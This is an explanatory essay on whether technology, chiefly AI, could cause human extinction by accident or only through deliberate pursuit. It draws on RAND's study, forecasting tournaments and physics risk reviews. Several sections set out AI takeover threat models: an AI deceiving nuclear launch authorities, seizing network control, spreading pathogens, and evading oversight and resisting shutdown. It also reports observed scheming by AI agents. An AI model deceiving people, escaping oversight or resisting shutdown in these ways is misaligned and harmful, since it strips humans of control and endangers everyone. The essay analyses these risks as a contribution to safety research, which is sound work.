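# Could Advanced Technology Cause Human Extinction by Accident, or Only Through Deliberate Pursuit?

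## What counts as extinction, accident and deliberate pursuit

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Asteroid impacts, enormous volcanic eruptions and other natural hazards could cause it, but good evidence on how often they occur puts the odds extremely low. The risk from technology is harder to judge because nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have short histories or none. *Extinction of the human species*, a literature review, finds far greater uncertainty about threats of human origin than about natural ones.

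Researchers who take those threats seriously disagree about what it would take for one of them to kill everybody. Some think humans are too numerous, scattered and adaptable to die out unless some actor, human or artificial, aims at that result and keeps working towards it. Others think extinction could result from an accident, the side effects of an AI pursuing something else, or the combined effect of ordinary economic decisions. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using "extinction", "accident" and "intentional" in different senses.

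### Extinction, catastrophe, collapse and loss of control

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. Researchers often set the threshold at 10 percent of the population, which today would mean about 820 million deaths, with more than seven billion people still alive.

Collapse concerns what survivors can build. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call it irreversible when humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Jhrosenberg, a forecasting researcher writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, defined it numerically as either annual global output below $1 trillion or a population below one million, lasting at least a million consecutive years. If 900,000 people lived on Earth throughout that time, civilisation would have collapsed under this definition, but humanity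 would not be extinct.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a permanent loss of human influence over the future as separate from extinction, since people might survive it and even prosper.

Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" as an umbrella term for the worst of these outcomes. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys ways to define it, several of them based on events about as bad as premature extinction. The word "premature" is needed because the universe will not support life forever, so humanity will eventually go extinct. Her examples include catastrophes that humanity survives, such as a nuclear war after which people live at subsistence level and advanced technology never returns, or a totalitarian regime that technology makes permanent.

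Public discussion tends to blur these distinctions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes a disaster on this scale. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put it at 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. Some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control, so readers can't safely compare these figures, let alone treat them as the probability of extinction.

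An argument that establishes one of these outcomes does not establish the others. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that to show that a catastrophe would cause extinction, one must explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail, and evidence that a disaster could kill a billion people does not explain this. *Extinction of the human species* similarly argues that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage justify strong preventive effort as catastrophes, but that it remains unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction.

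Forecasters also distinguish catastrophe from extinction. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the chance of each by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. These estimates are uncertain. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion didn't change either group's forecasts much, and that in a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. The gap between catastrophe and extinction is probably more reliable than either number,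 because the same people answered both questions.

The outcomes may still be causally connected. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to a sceptical study by the US policy institute RAND, argues that an AI which had taken control would probably keep it, and so could take its time in causing extinction. If so, loss of control makes later extinction easier. Showing that such an AI would seek human extinction, or cause it as a side effect, still requires a further argument.

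### How high the bar is

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in July 2026. If a disaster kills a share *L* of a population *N*, *N* × (1 − *L*) people remain.

| Share of humanity killed | People left alive |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99994% | about 5,000 |
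| 99.99999% | 820 |

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who led the RAND study, makes the same point in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team counted only a complete wipeout as extinction, and he notes that a pathogen with 99.99 percent lethality would leave more than 800,000 people alive. The choice of population estimate hardly matters. The figure of 8.3 billion in *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, would give 830,000 survivors.

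Vermeer's figure also assumes the worst case for spread, in which everyone catches the disease. Lethality is the share of infected people who die. If a disease killed 99.99 percent of those it infected but missed one person in a hundred, about 83 million people would survive, nearly all of them because they were never infected. When lethality is already this high, the number of survivors depends far more on how many people escape infection than on any further increase in lethality.

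Some forecasting studies, including the 2022 tournament, use a definition slightly broader than literal extinction and count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. In a population of 8.2 billion, about 99.99994 percent of people would have to die to reach that threshold. The threshold makes forecasts easier to score, but Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so the tournament could count humanity as extinct when he would still consider recovery possible.

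Moral views differ on how much worse extinction is than a disaster that leaves a few thousand survivors. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes a view on which extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills, which would make it not much worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. On many other moral views, extinction is far worse because survivors can have descendants.

### Four grades of intention

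Deliberate pursuit is sustained action by an actor whose goal is that no humans survive. An example would be a terrorist group that spreads an engineered virus, hoping to kill everyone, and then attacks any survivors.

In cases of lesser intent, someone means to do limited harm but kills far more people than intended. For example, a government might go to war over a border province, intending to kill some people, and end up in a nuclear exchange that kills billions.

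A side effect is harm that an actor causes while pursuing another goal. The actor does not seek the harm but may foresee it. For example, people who burn coal for electricity know that it warms the planet, and most would prefer that it did not.

Accidents are harms that nobody intended or knowingly accepted, such as the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory that had taken precautions.

The borders between these categories are less firm than the definitions suggest. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sort man-made dangers by what the people responsible know and want, and by how many of them it takes to cause the harm. Under their scheme, an activity can change category even if people carry it on as before. Builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it caused disease, and the illness in those years was an accident. Once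 the industry knew, further illness from asbestos was a side effect. The harm from fossil fuels went from accident to side effect in the same way, over many decades.

War is hard to classify for a different reason. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class it as intentional harm, but add that in most conflicts the harm is only a means to something else. A general who orders a bombardment intends the deaths it causes, but does not necessarily intend any particular number of deaths, let alone human extinction.

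### Starting a disaster and finishing it

Each grade describes somebody's state of mind, so the grade can depend on which stage of a disaster one looks at. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide extinction into three phases, in which the damage starts, grows to a global scale, and reaches the people who are still alive. Prevention is the defence against the first phase, response against the second, and resilience, the capacity to survive a shock and recover, against the third. When they classify a virus that terrorists release and that eventually kills everyone, they use "malicious" only for its origin, and their labels for the later phases describe how it spreads.

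Whether anyone intended the first event is a separate question from whether the process needs someone who intends to keep it going until nobody is left. Suppose engineers try to build a useful assistant but mistakenly build an AI with its own aims, which then sets out to kill every human. The extinction is accidental in origin, but the AI carries it out deliberately. Governments could also start a war on purpose, and if its effects on climate and harvests went on to kill the survivors, extinction would follow without anyone having to continue the war.

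In his article, Vermeer writes that none of his team's AI scenarios "could happen by accident". Even after society began to collapse, he says, an AI would have to take follow-up actions to reach the people who had survived. He later allows that someone might create an AI with everything it needed for this, including the goal of extinction, "perhaps even unintentionally". These statements can both be true, because someone could give an AI the goal of extinction by mistake and the AI would still have to pursue it deliberately.

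Records of how often laboratory errors or terrorist plots cause harm are evidence about how disasters begin, but they don't show whether scattered survivors could hold out with nobody hunting them. Even if only a persistent adversary could kill every survivor, carelessness would still be dangerous because it might create such an adversary.

### How a definition can decide the answer

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a short decision tree to classify hypothetical omnicides, which are killings of all or almost all humans, whether or not anyone intended them. It leaves out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, in which nobody is killed. If no intent to kill lay behind the deaths, the omnicide is unintentional. Otherwise, the tree classifies it by who held that intent: a state, another institution such as a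 company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. Every case fits at least one of these five classes, and a case that fits several goes into the first that applies, in the order given here.

The scheme is clear, but its treatment of war is contentious. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, rival states leave their borders to fleets of armed drones with fixed rules for retaliation. One incursion triggers a response that provokes further retaliation, leaders who want to stop look weak at home, and the fighting spreads until almost all humans are dead. Although no one in the story wants this outcome, Critch and Tsimerman class it as intentional omnicide by states, because someone intended to kill someone and the other deaths followed from that. They defend this choice by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent.

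*People v. Scott* (1996), a Supreme Court of California case, is an ordinary example of the doctrine of transferred intent. Two men fired from a car at a man they wanted to kill, missed him, and killed a teenager nearby. The court held that they could be liable for a crime as serious as the one they had attempted. It acknowledged, borrowing a scholar's phrase, that the transfer of intent from one victim to another is a "bare-faced" legal fiction. The doctrine reflects a policy that killers should not face a lighter charge because of bad aim.

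Transferred intent is harder to apply to a world war than the analogy implies. The drone war kills its intended victims along with everybody else, and the Supreme Court of California found that earlier rulings conflicted on cases where both the target and a bystander die. One appeal court had refused to apply the doctrine in such a case, reasoning that a person who plans two killings is more culpable than one who plans a single killing and causes another by mistake. The Supreme Court declined to settle the point. Westen (2013), in *The Significance of Transferred Intent*, holds that the unintended victim must also be reasonably foreseeable and must suffer from the same kind of threat that the attacker unleashed on the target. Civilians in a neutral country whom the drones shot might meet both conditions. People who starved after trade broke down would seem to fail the second, so a single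 war would produce both intentional and unintentional deaths.

The larger problem is that transferred intent determines how much blame a killer deserves, which has no bearing on whether a process could reach the last survivors without anyone trying to reach them. Critch and Tsimerman's rule is defensible for their purpose of describing who, if anyone, would be primarily responsible for an omnicide.

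RAND's researchers applied a much narrower test. Their report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes at length, found extinction implausible in the scenarios they studied unless some actor was "intentionally seeking that outcome". The outcome in question is extinction itself, so an intent to win a war or kill an enemy does not qualify. If each of the following cases ended with no survivors, the tests would sort them like this:

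| Case | Did anyone intend to kill? | Did anyone seek extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| A small group plots to kill every human and succeeds | Yes | Yes |
| Automated forces escalate a war between states | Yes | No |
| A company fighting governments releases a pathogen to force a bargain | Yes | No |
| AI systems in control turn people and other living things into raw material | Yes | Doubtful: the deaths are a means to something else |
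| A machine economy abandons farming and people starve | No | No |

The broad and narrow tests give different results for the cases in the middle of the table, and much of the argument is about those wars, failed threats and indifferent machines. Anyone who uses the broad test can say that extinction would almost certainly involve intent, but they would be claiming little, since nearly any war would count as support. The same claim is much stronger under the narrow test, because a single plausible war that left nobody alive would refute it.

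The outcomes also differ. Critch and Tsimerman describe a war that kills "almost all humans", and in their story about the company "most humans die". If even one person in ten thousand survived either disaster, 820,000 people would remain, and RAND's researchers would not count it as extinction.

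## The view that only an actor aiming at extinction could achieve it

People who think extinction would take deliberate pursuit argue that a disaster nobody directs will miss some people, so somebody would have to find and kill the survivors. An epidemic ends when it can no longer reach new people, and a war stops when one side gives up or the weapons run out, so either could end without reaching a family on a remote island.

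*Extinction of the human species* states that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments in which humans live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Human efforts to understand the threat and respond to it would also have to fall short. But the review also holds that some potential catastrophes are too large for people today to avoid or defend against.

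RAND's Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon make the main recent case for the view in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament had reasoned similarly.

### Trying to refute a hypothesis

Vermeer began the project as a sceptic. He writes in Scientific American that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than AI doom, and that his team doubted forecasters' probabilities of extinction would help policymakers much. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, wanted a claim they could test, so they chose the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They expected it to hold because no tool an AI might acquire seemed able to reach everyone.

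A single counterexample would refute the hypothesis, so the team tried to construct one. They took three dangers commonly regarded as existential threats (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and worked out how an AI might use each to kill everybody. They considered whether an AI could succeed, but not whether it would want to.

The method assumes that the AI wants to kill everyone and examines only whether it could, which in one respect favours the people who worry about AI. If such an AI could not kill everyone with a weapon it controlled, then an accident involving the same weapon presumably couldn't either.

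In another respect the method favours the sceptics, because the word "conclusively" puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is a threat. If a scenario might work but the team cannot show that it would, the hypothesis survives. That three people failed to find a conclusive scenario is weak evidence that none exists, because a cleverer adversary might find one.

### Nuclear weapons

The report, as quoted in The Sociable, considers three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might deliberately bring AI models into its nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people with authority to launch, either by sending messages that persuade them a strike is necessary or by falsifying technical data and signals. Or an advanced AI might gain unauthorised control through computer networks at a future time when safeguards are weak.

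Which of these happens hardly matters for the question of extinction, because the team then assumed the worst case, an AI that could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. They considered the explosions, the radioactive fallout and the nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet.

The explosions would miss most of the inhabited world. Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so there is roughly one warhead for every 12,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Qatar. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. On nuclear winter, Vermeer writes that even if an AI chose the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

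The comparison with the meteor is the weakest of these points. It shows that the shock would be smaller than one that caused a mass extinction, but a smaller shock might still drive humans extinct. Human survival would depend on food, climate and refuges, which other researchers have modelled in far more detail. RAND's team concluded that a single nuclear winter was unlikely to cause extinction, and found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

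If they are right, accidental nuclear war is not an extinction threat either. A war that began with a false alarm would use at most the same weapons, and commanders trying to win or retaliate would be less likely to kill everyone than someone trying to do so. The finding shows that nuclear weapons alone would probably fail to cause extinction even with intent, not that nuclear extinction requires intent. It therefore supports the deliberate-pursuit view only by removing one of the most obvious ways extinction might happen by mistake.

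### Pathogens

The team took pandemics more seriously. Societies have survived catastrophic natural plagues, but engineered diseases need not resemble natural ones. Vermeer writes that someone could probably design pathogens that together approached 100 percent lethality, and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly.

The obstacle was how people would behave. Communities that realised a species-ending pandemic was under way would cut themselves off, so the AI would have to get the infection to them anyway or kill them by other means. Meanwhile, it would be losing the workers who maintain its power supply and data centres. According to the report, the infrastructure on which AI now depends would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died. To kill everyone, an AI would therefore need robots that could do a wide range of physical work, or people still willing to help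 it.

The authors could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and they could not rule it out. The only reason it did not refute their hypothesis was that refuting it required a conclusive threat.

On this view, a pandemic could cause human extinction only if an actor aimed at it, for two reasons. Somebody would have to carry out a series of steps to create and release a disease capable of it, and somebody would then have to act against isolated groups. The second reason matters more to whether an accident could be enough. A laboratory might release a dangerous pathogen by mistake, but somebody would still have to track down the communities that had closed their borders. This reasoning assumes that at least some communities would isolate themselves in time, or would already be isolated when the disease appeared.

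### Greenhouse gases

The team did not think the familiar kind of climate change threatened human extinction, even if an AI accelerated it. They expected people to move to whatever parts of the planet remained habitable, as far as the poles if necessary.

But some gases that industry can produce in large quantities trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred megatons, which is less than the mass of plastic the world makes every year, would heat the planet until humans could not live anywhere on it.

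Of the scenarios examined, this one came closest to killing everybody, and the report calls it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The hypothesis concerned extinction by AI, and the report hesitates to call the scenario an actual falsification because it was unclear what AI would contribute. AI mattered less here than in the other scenarios, since a human organisation with enough factories might in principle do the same thing.

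On this view, nobody could cause extinction with these gases unintentionally. Production on such a scale would attract attention, and governments monitor some of the gases, so the actor would have to conceal the factories, their purpose and the effects of the emissions. An organisation hiding all of this would know roughly what the emissions would do.

Unlike the argument about pandemics, this one depends little on how widely people are dispersed. Heat would reach isolated communities along with everyone else, and the gases would keep trapping it for centuries without further human action, so nobody would need to pursue survivors. The intention has to be present at the start, while the factories are running, and the case for this rests on a judgement about motives and monitoring.

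### The four requirements

From the three scenarios, the team drew up four things that an AI would need to cause extinction:

- an objective to cause human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover what it is doing until too late
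- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. Some look closer to being achieved than others. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown before it could cause doomsday. That list overlaps with RAND's points about deception and physical control. Axios also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, but noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

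Some scenarios may not need all four. Vermeer argues that an AI must be able to survive without people because it would need to take follow-up actions, but this applies much better to pandemics than to greenhouse gases. An AI that spread a pathogen would have to outlast its human maintainers to reach the last communities, whereas if it had released enough heat-trapping gas, the planet would keep warming even after the AI shut down.

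The objective also differs in kind from the rest of the list. Control, deception and self-maintenance are abilities that would help an AI pursue almost any ambitious goal. The objective is what makes the extinction deliberate, so the claim that extinction requires intent depends entirely on whether the objective belongs on the list. The team's method could not settle this alone, because they studied attempts at extinction. Studying attempts can show what an attempt would require, but it can't rule out extinction without one.

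Vermeer concedes that someone might unintentionally create an AI that meets all four requirements, including the objective. He points out that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have observed systems with the capacity for scheming and deception. His concession makes the RAND finding much less reassuring than it first sounds, because people's safety would depend partly on how often training gives an AI such an objective by mistake, which can't be estimated from the four requirements.

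His policy advice fits this uncertainty fairly well. He opposes halting AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. The first three would make extinction harder to cause, whether the threat came from a terrorist group or a carelessly built AI.

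### From three scenarios to a general rule

The report's finding about intent covers only "the three scenarios examined in this study", and the report adds that even an actor seeking extinction would face significant constraints. The broader claim that *any* extinction would require such an actor needs a further premise.

One possible assumption is that nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases are the only serious extinction threats. The team did not need to assume this, because they chose these three as dangers people commonly worry about. Known dangers are a poor guide to what a more capable actor might invent, and the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the team gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three.

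A better candidate is a general principle about how disasters work, which might run like this:

1. Some disasters affect people unevenly, and these leave survivors unless somebody goes after them.
2. Other disasters make the whole planet uninhabitable, and these are so large that nobody would cause one without wanting extinction.
3. So in either case, extinction needs somebody who wants it.

The claim that disasters affect people unevenly is plausible. Nuclear war and pandemics both illustrate it, and it doesn't depend on knowing every weapon in advance. A critic could challenge it by describing an undirected process that would kill everyone, but the size and spread of the human population make that difficult.

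The claim about planetary disasters is weaker. It is convincing for accidents, because nobody manufactures hundreds of megatons of a regulated chemical by mistake, but less convincing for side effects. An actor might deliberately change the whole planet for some reason other than causing extinction, and be indifferent to the people living on it. RAND's team inferred intent partly from the need to hide from human observers, but an actor that humans could no longer stop would have no need to hide.

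Treating disasters one at a time is also a problem because, as the authors point out, a capable adversary might combine methods. For example, a pathogen might not have to remain more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors had gathered. This supports the deliberate-pursuit view, since someone would have to aim those strikes at the survivors.

But RAND's own report contains an exception to the intent rule, because disasters can also combine without anyone arranging it. The report says that a collapse would make the remaining population more vulnerable to later natural catastrophes, so there could be "a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving human ...". If a war left 5,000 people and a volcanic eruption or a natural epidemic killed them 300 years later, humanity would be extinct without anyone having pursued the survivors.

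The exception matters more the longer the population would stay small. If 5,000 people increased by 1 percent a year, they would number a million after about 530 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it would take about 5,300 years. If, for illustration, each century brought a 1 percent chance of a natural disaster large enough to kill everyone in so small a group, the chance of extinction would be about 5 percent over the shorter period and about 41 percent over the longer one. The real hazard is unknown and would change as the population grew and spread, but slow recovery could turn a survivable accident into extinction.

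None of the three dangers the team examined seems likely to kill everyone quickly through a mistake alone. This conclusion is narrower than the general rule that only an actor aiming at extinction could achieve it.

### What forecasters thought in 2022

RAND's team distrusted probability forecasts, but participants in the largest forecasting exercise on extinction made much the same argument about survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four stages, they discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

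Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the question is whether humanity will exist in 2100. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments and used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will say. The method rests on the hope that people who understand others' reasoning well also judge the future well. Its record on short-range questions somewhat supports that hope, but nobody has shown that it works for forecasts many decades ahead.

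The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 3 percent, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports a superforecaster median of 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, for 2030.

One team said that perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. It reasoned that finding and killing that many people would take enormous resources, which suggested that an "AI would have to be explicitly focused on causing human extinction". Another team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, who don't rely on the rest of civilisation.

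The forecasters also considered incentives, which RAND's team had set aside. One team argued that an AI seeking raw materials would be unlikely to search every jungle village for them, and that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would face little threat from the villagers. Another team compared such people to raccoons, which pose so little threat that an AGI would not bother to exterminate them. RAND argued that extinction requires an actor to aim at it, and the forecasters argued that few AIs would have a reason to do so. Someone who accepts both arguments will put a low probability on extinction, even if they expect AI to become very powerful.

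Some tournament participants disagreed, arguing that an advanced AI might develop technologies nobody has yet thought of, or might kill everyone by altering the environment for its own purposes. The incentive argument has little force in the second case, because an AI that changed the air or the climate would not have to go to the villages to kill the people there.

The tournament also produced superforecasters' median forecasts for different dangers. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

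| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | about 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The last column is only a rough guide, because dividing one median by another doesn't give the probability any particular forecaster had in mind. But the differences are large, and these forecasters seem to have thought that a disaster caused by AI was much more likely than the others to end in extinction.

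In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested an explanation: people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, and even the worst pandemic might miss some of them, but an AI could deliberately hunt survivors down. He also suggested that forecasters might expect some AI disasters to stop short of extinction because the AI was not enough of an agent to go on and kill the survivors, as when it helps terrorists build a weapon. Both suggestions are guesses about participants' reasoning, but they fit the teams' written arguments.

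### What changed when forecasters assumed general AI

A low forecast might reflect doubt that powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had appeared by 2070. It defined AGI as AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world about as much as that would.

Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose to 1 percent, from 0.225 percent for extinction caused by AI without that assumption. Among the just over 20 domain experts who answered, it rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. For extinction by 2200, the median was 3 percent among the superforecasters and 7 percent among the experts.

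The before-and-after comparison isn't exact. The original question covered only extinction caused by AI and used the 5,000-survivor threshold, while the later one asked about extinction from any cause and didn't mention the threshold. Including other causes would tend to raise the answers, while a stricter reading of "extinction" would tend to lower them.

Yet even after granting that AGI would arrive, most superforecasters remained confident that humanity would survive the century. Doubts about the technology therefore explain only part of their optimism. The difficulty of reaching every survivor may explain some of the rest, but so may other arguments the teams recorded, such as that people would refuse to give AI control of dangerous systems or that regulation would work. The median forecast doesn't show how much weight the superforecasters gave each argument.

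The forecasts may not have been well informed. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalled in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype. The experts may have leaned the other way. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated extinction as a priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Some 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

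### How the forecasts have fared

Participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their forecasts show what informed people believed before the fastest period of AI progress, and the dates for some of their shorter-range predictions have now passed.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

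| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The experts did better here, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both overestimated progress in green technology, such as hydrogen made with renewable electricity and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The AI results therefore don't show that superforecasters are poor forecasters in general, or that they underestimate every technology.

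The institute also found that individual forecasters did not outperform a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, and the rule does well on those. It would also have correctly predicted human survival in every year so far, and would fail only in the year humans went extinct. A good score on such questions is therefore weak evidence of someone's ability to judge a risk of extinction.

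The most accurate forecasters didn't agree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on any of the long-range risks. The experts' better results on AI therefore don't establish that 3 percent was a better estimate than 0.38 percent.

Later forecasts erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions after the 2022 tournament, when they already knew about ChatGPT and its successors. They and the general public still underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate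 of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median respondent expected that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, found by its AI agents. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

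The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found in spring 2026 that the experts and superforecasters on its current panel expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that closed in June, in which both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Neither result is a new estimate of extinction risk, and a person could accept both and still believe that extinction would require an actor aiming at it.

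The forecasters' underestimates of AI progress weaken some parts of the argument about survivors more than others. They don't change the fact that two million people live in the Sahara, but they do cast doubt on the forecasters' judgement that finding such people would take too many resources, because that judgement depended on what an AI could do. A more capable system could search with fewer resources, maintain itself with less human help and deceive people for longer. Greater ability would not, however, give it a reason to search. The claim that extinction would be too difficult has therefore lost more support than the claim that an AI would need to aim at it.

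The two sides may not converge soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which sceptics and people concerned about AI each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the subject and learned to summarise one another's arguments well. When each sceptic was paired with a concerned participant, the median gap between their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 22.7 percentage points. The institute looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might narrow this gap, but it expected one of the best to narrow it by only about 1.2 points.

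## The view that a single technological accident could be enough

People who think a single technological accident could cause human extinction argue that some disasters might not stop before they reach everyone. A careless camper can start a forest fire that burns for weeks, whether or not anyone wants it to. The opposing view, that extinction requires someone who wants it, assumes that an undirected disaster will stop in time.

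An accident would have to meet demanding conditions to kill everyone. It would have to start a process that spreads by itself, as fires and infections do, or that changes something everyone depends on, such as the air. The process would have to move too fast for people to stop it or be noticed too late, and it would have to leave no refuge where people could live and have children. Someone would also have to be able to start it by mistake.

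The proposed accidents come from physics, biology and atmospheric chemistry. The physics accidents would kill everyone, but they almost certainly cannot happen. Damage to the ozone layer did happen, but slowly enough for people to stop it. The biological accidents are harder to judge.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues on the American atomic bomb programme whether a nuclear explosion could make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release heat, which would make more nitrogen fuse, and the reaction might spread around the world. A single test would then kill everyone, including the people who ordered it.

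Hans Bethe, another physicist on the programme, soon concluded that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, because air hot enough for fusion would radiate energy away faster than fusion could replace it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report from August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, until losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated the air that much. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

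The physicists gave different accounts of the remaining doubt. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible, not just unlikely. Governments have since carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, one of them about two thousand times as powerful as the first, without igniting the atmosphere, which supports Bethe's view.

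### Colliders

Particle colliders, which smash beams of particles together at close to the speed of light, later raised similar fears. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examined three possible disasters. The machine might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might produce a "strangelet", a clump of matter containing an unusual type of quark, which would convert ordinary atomic nuclei into more of itself. Or it might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light.

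Any of these would kill everyone, even people on remote islands, without further human action. The reviewers nevertheless saw no reason to delay the machine.

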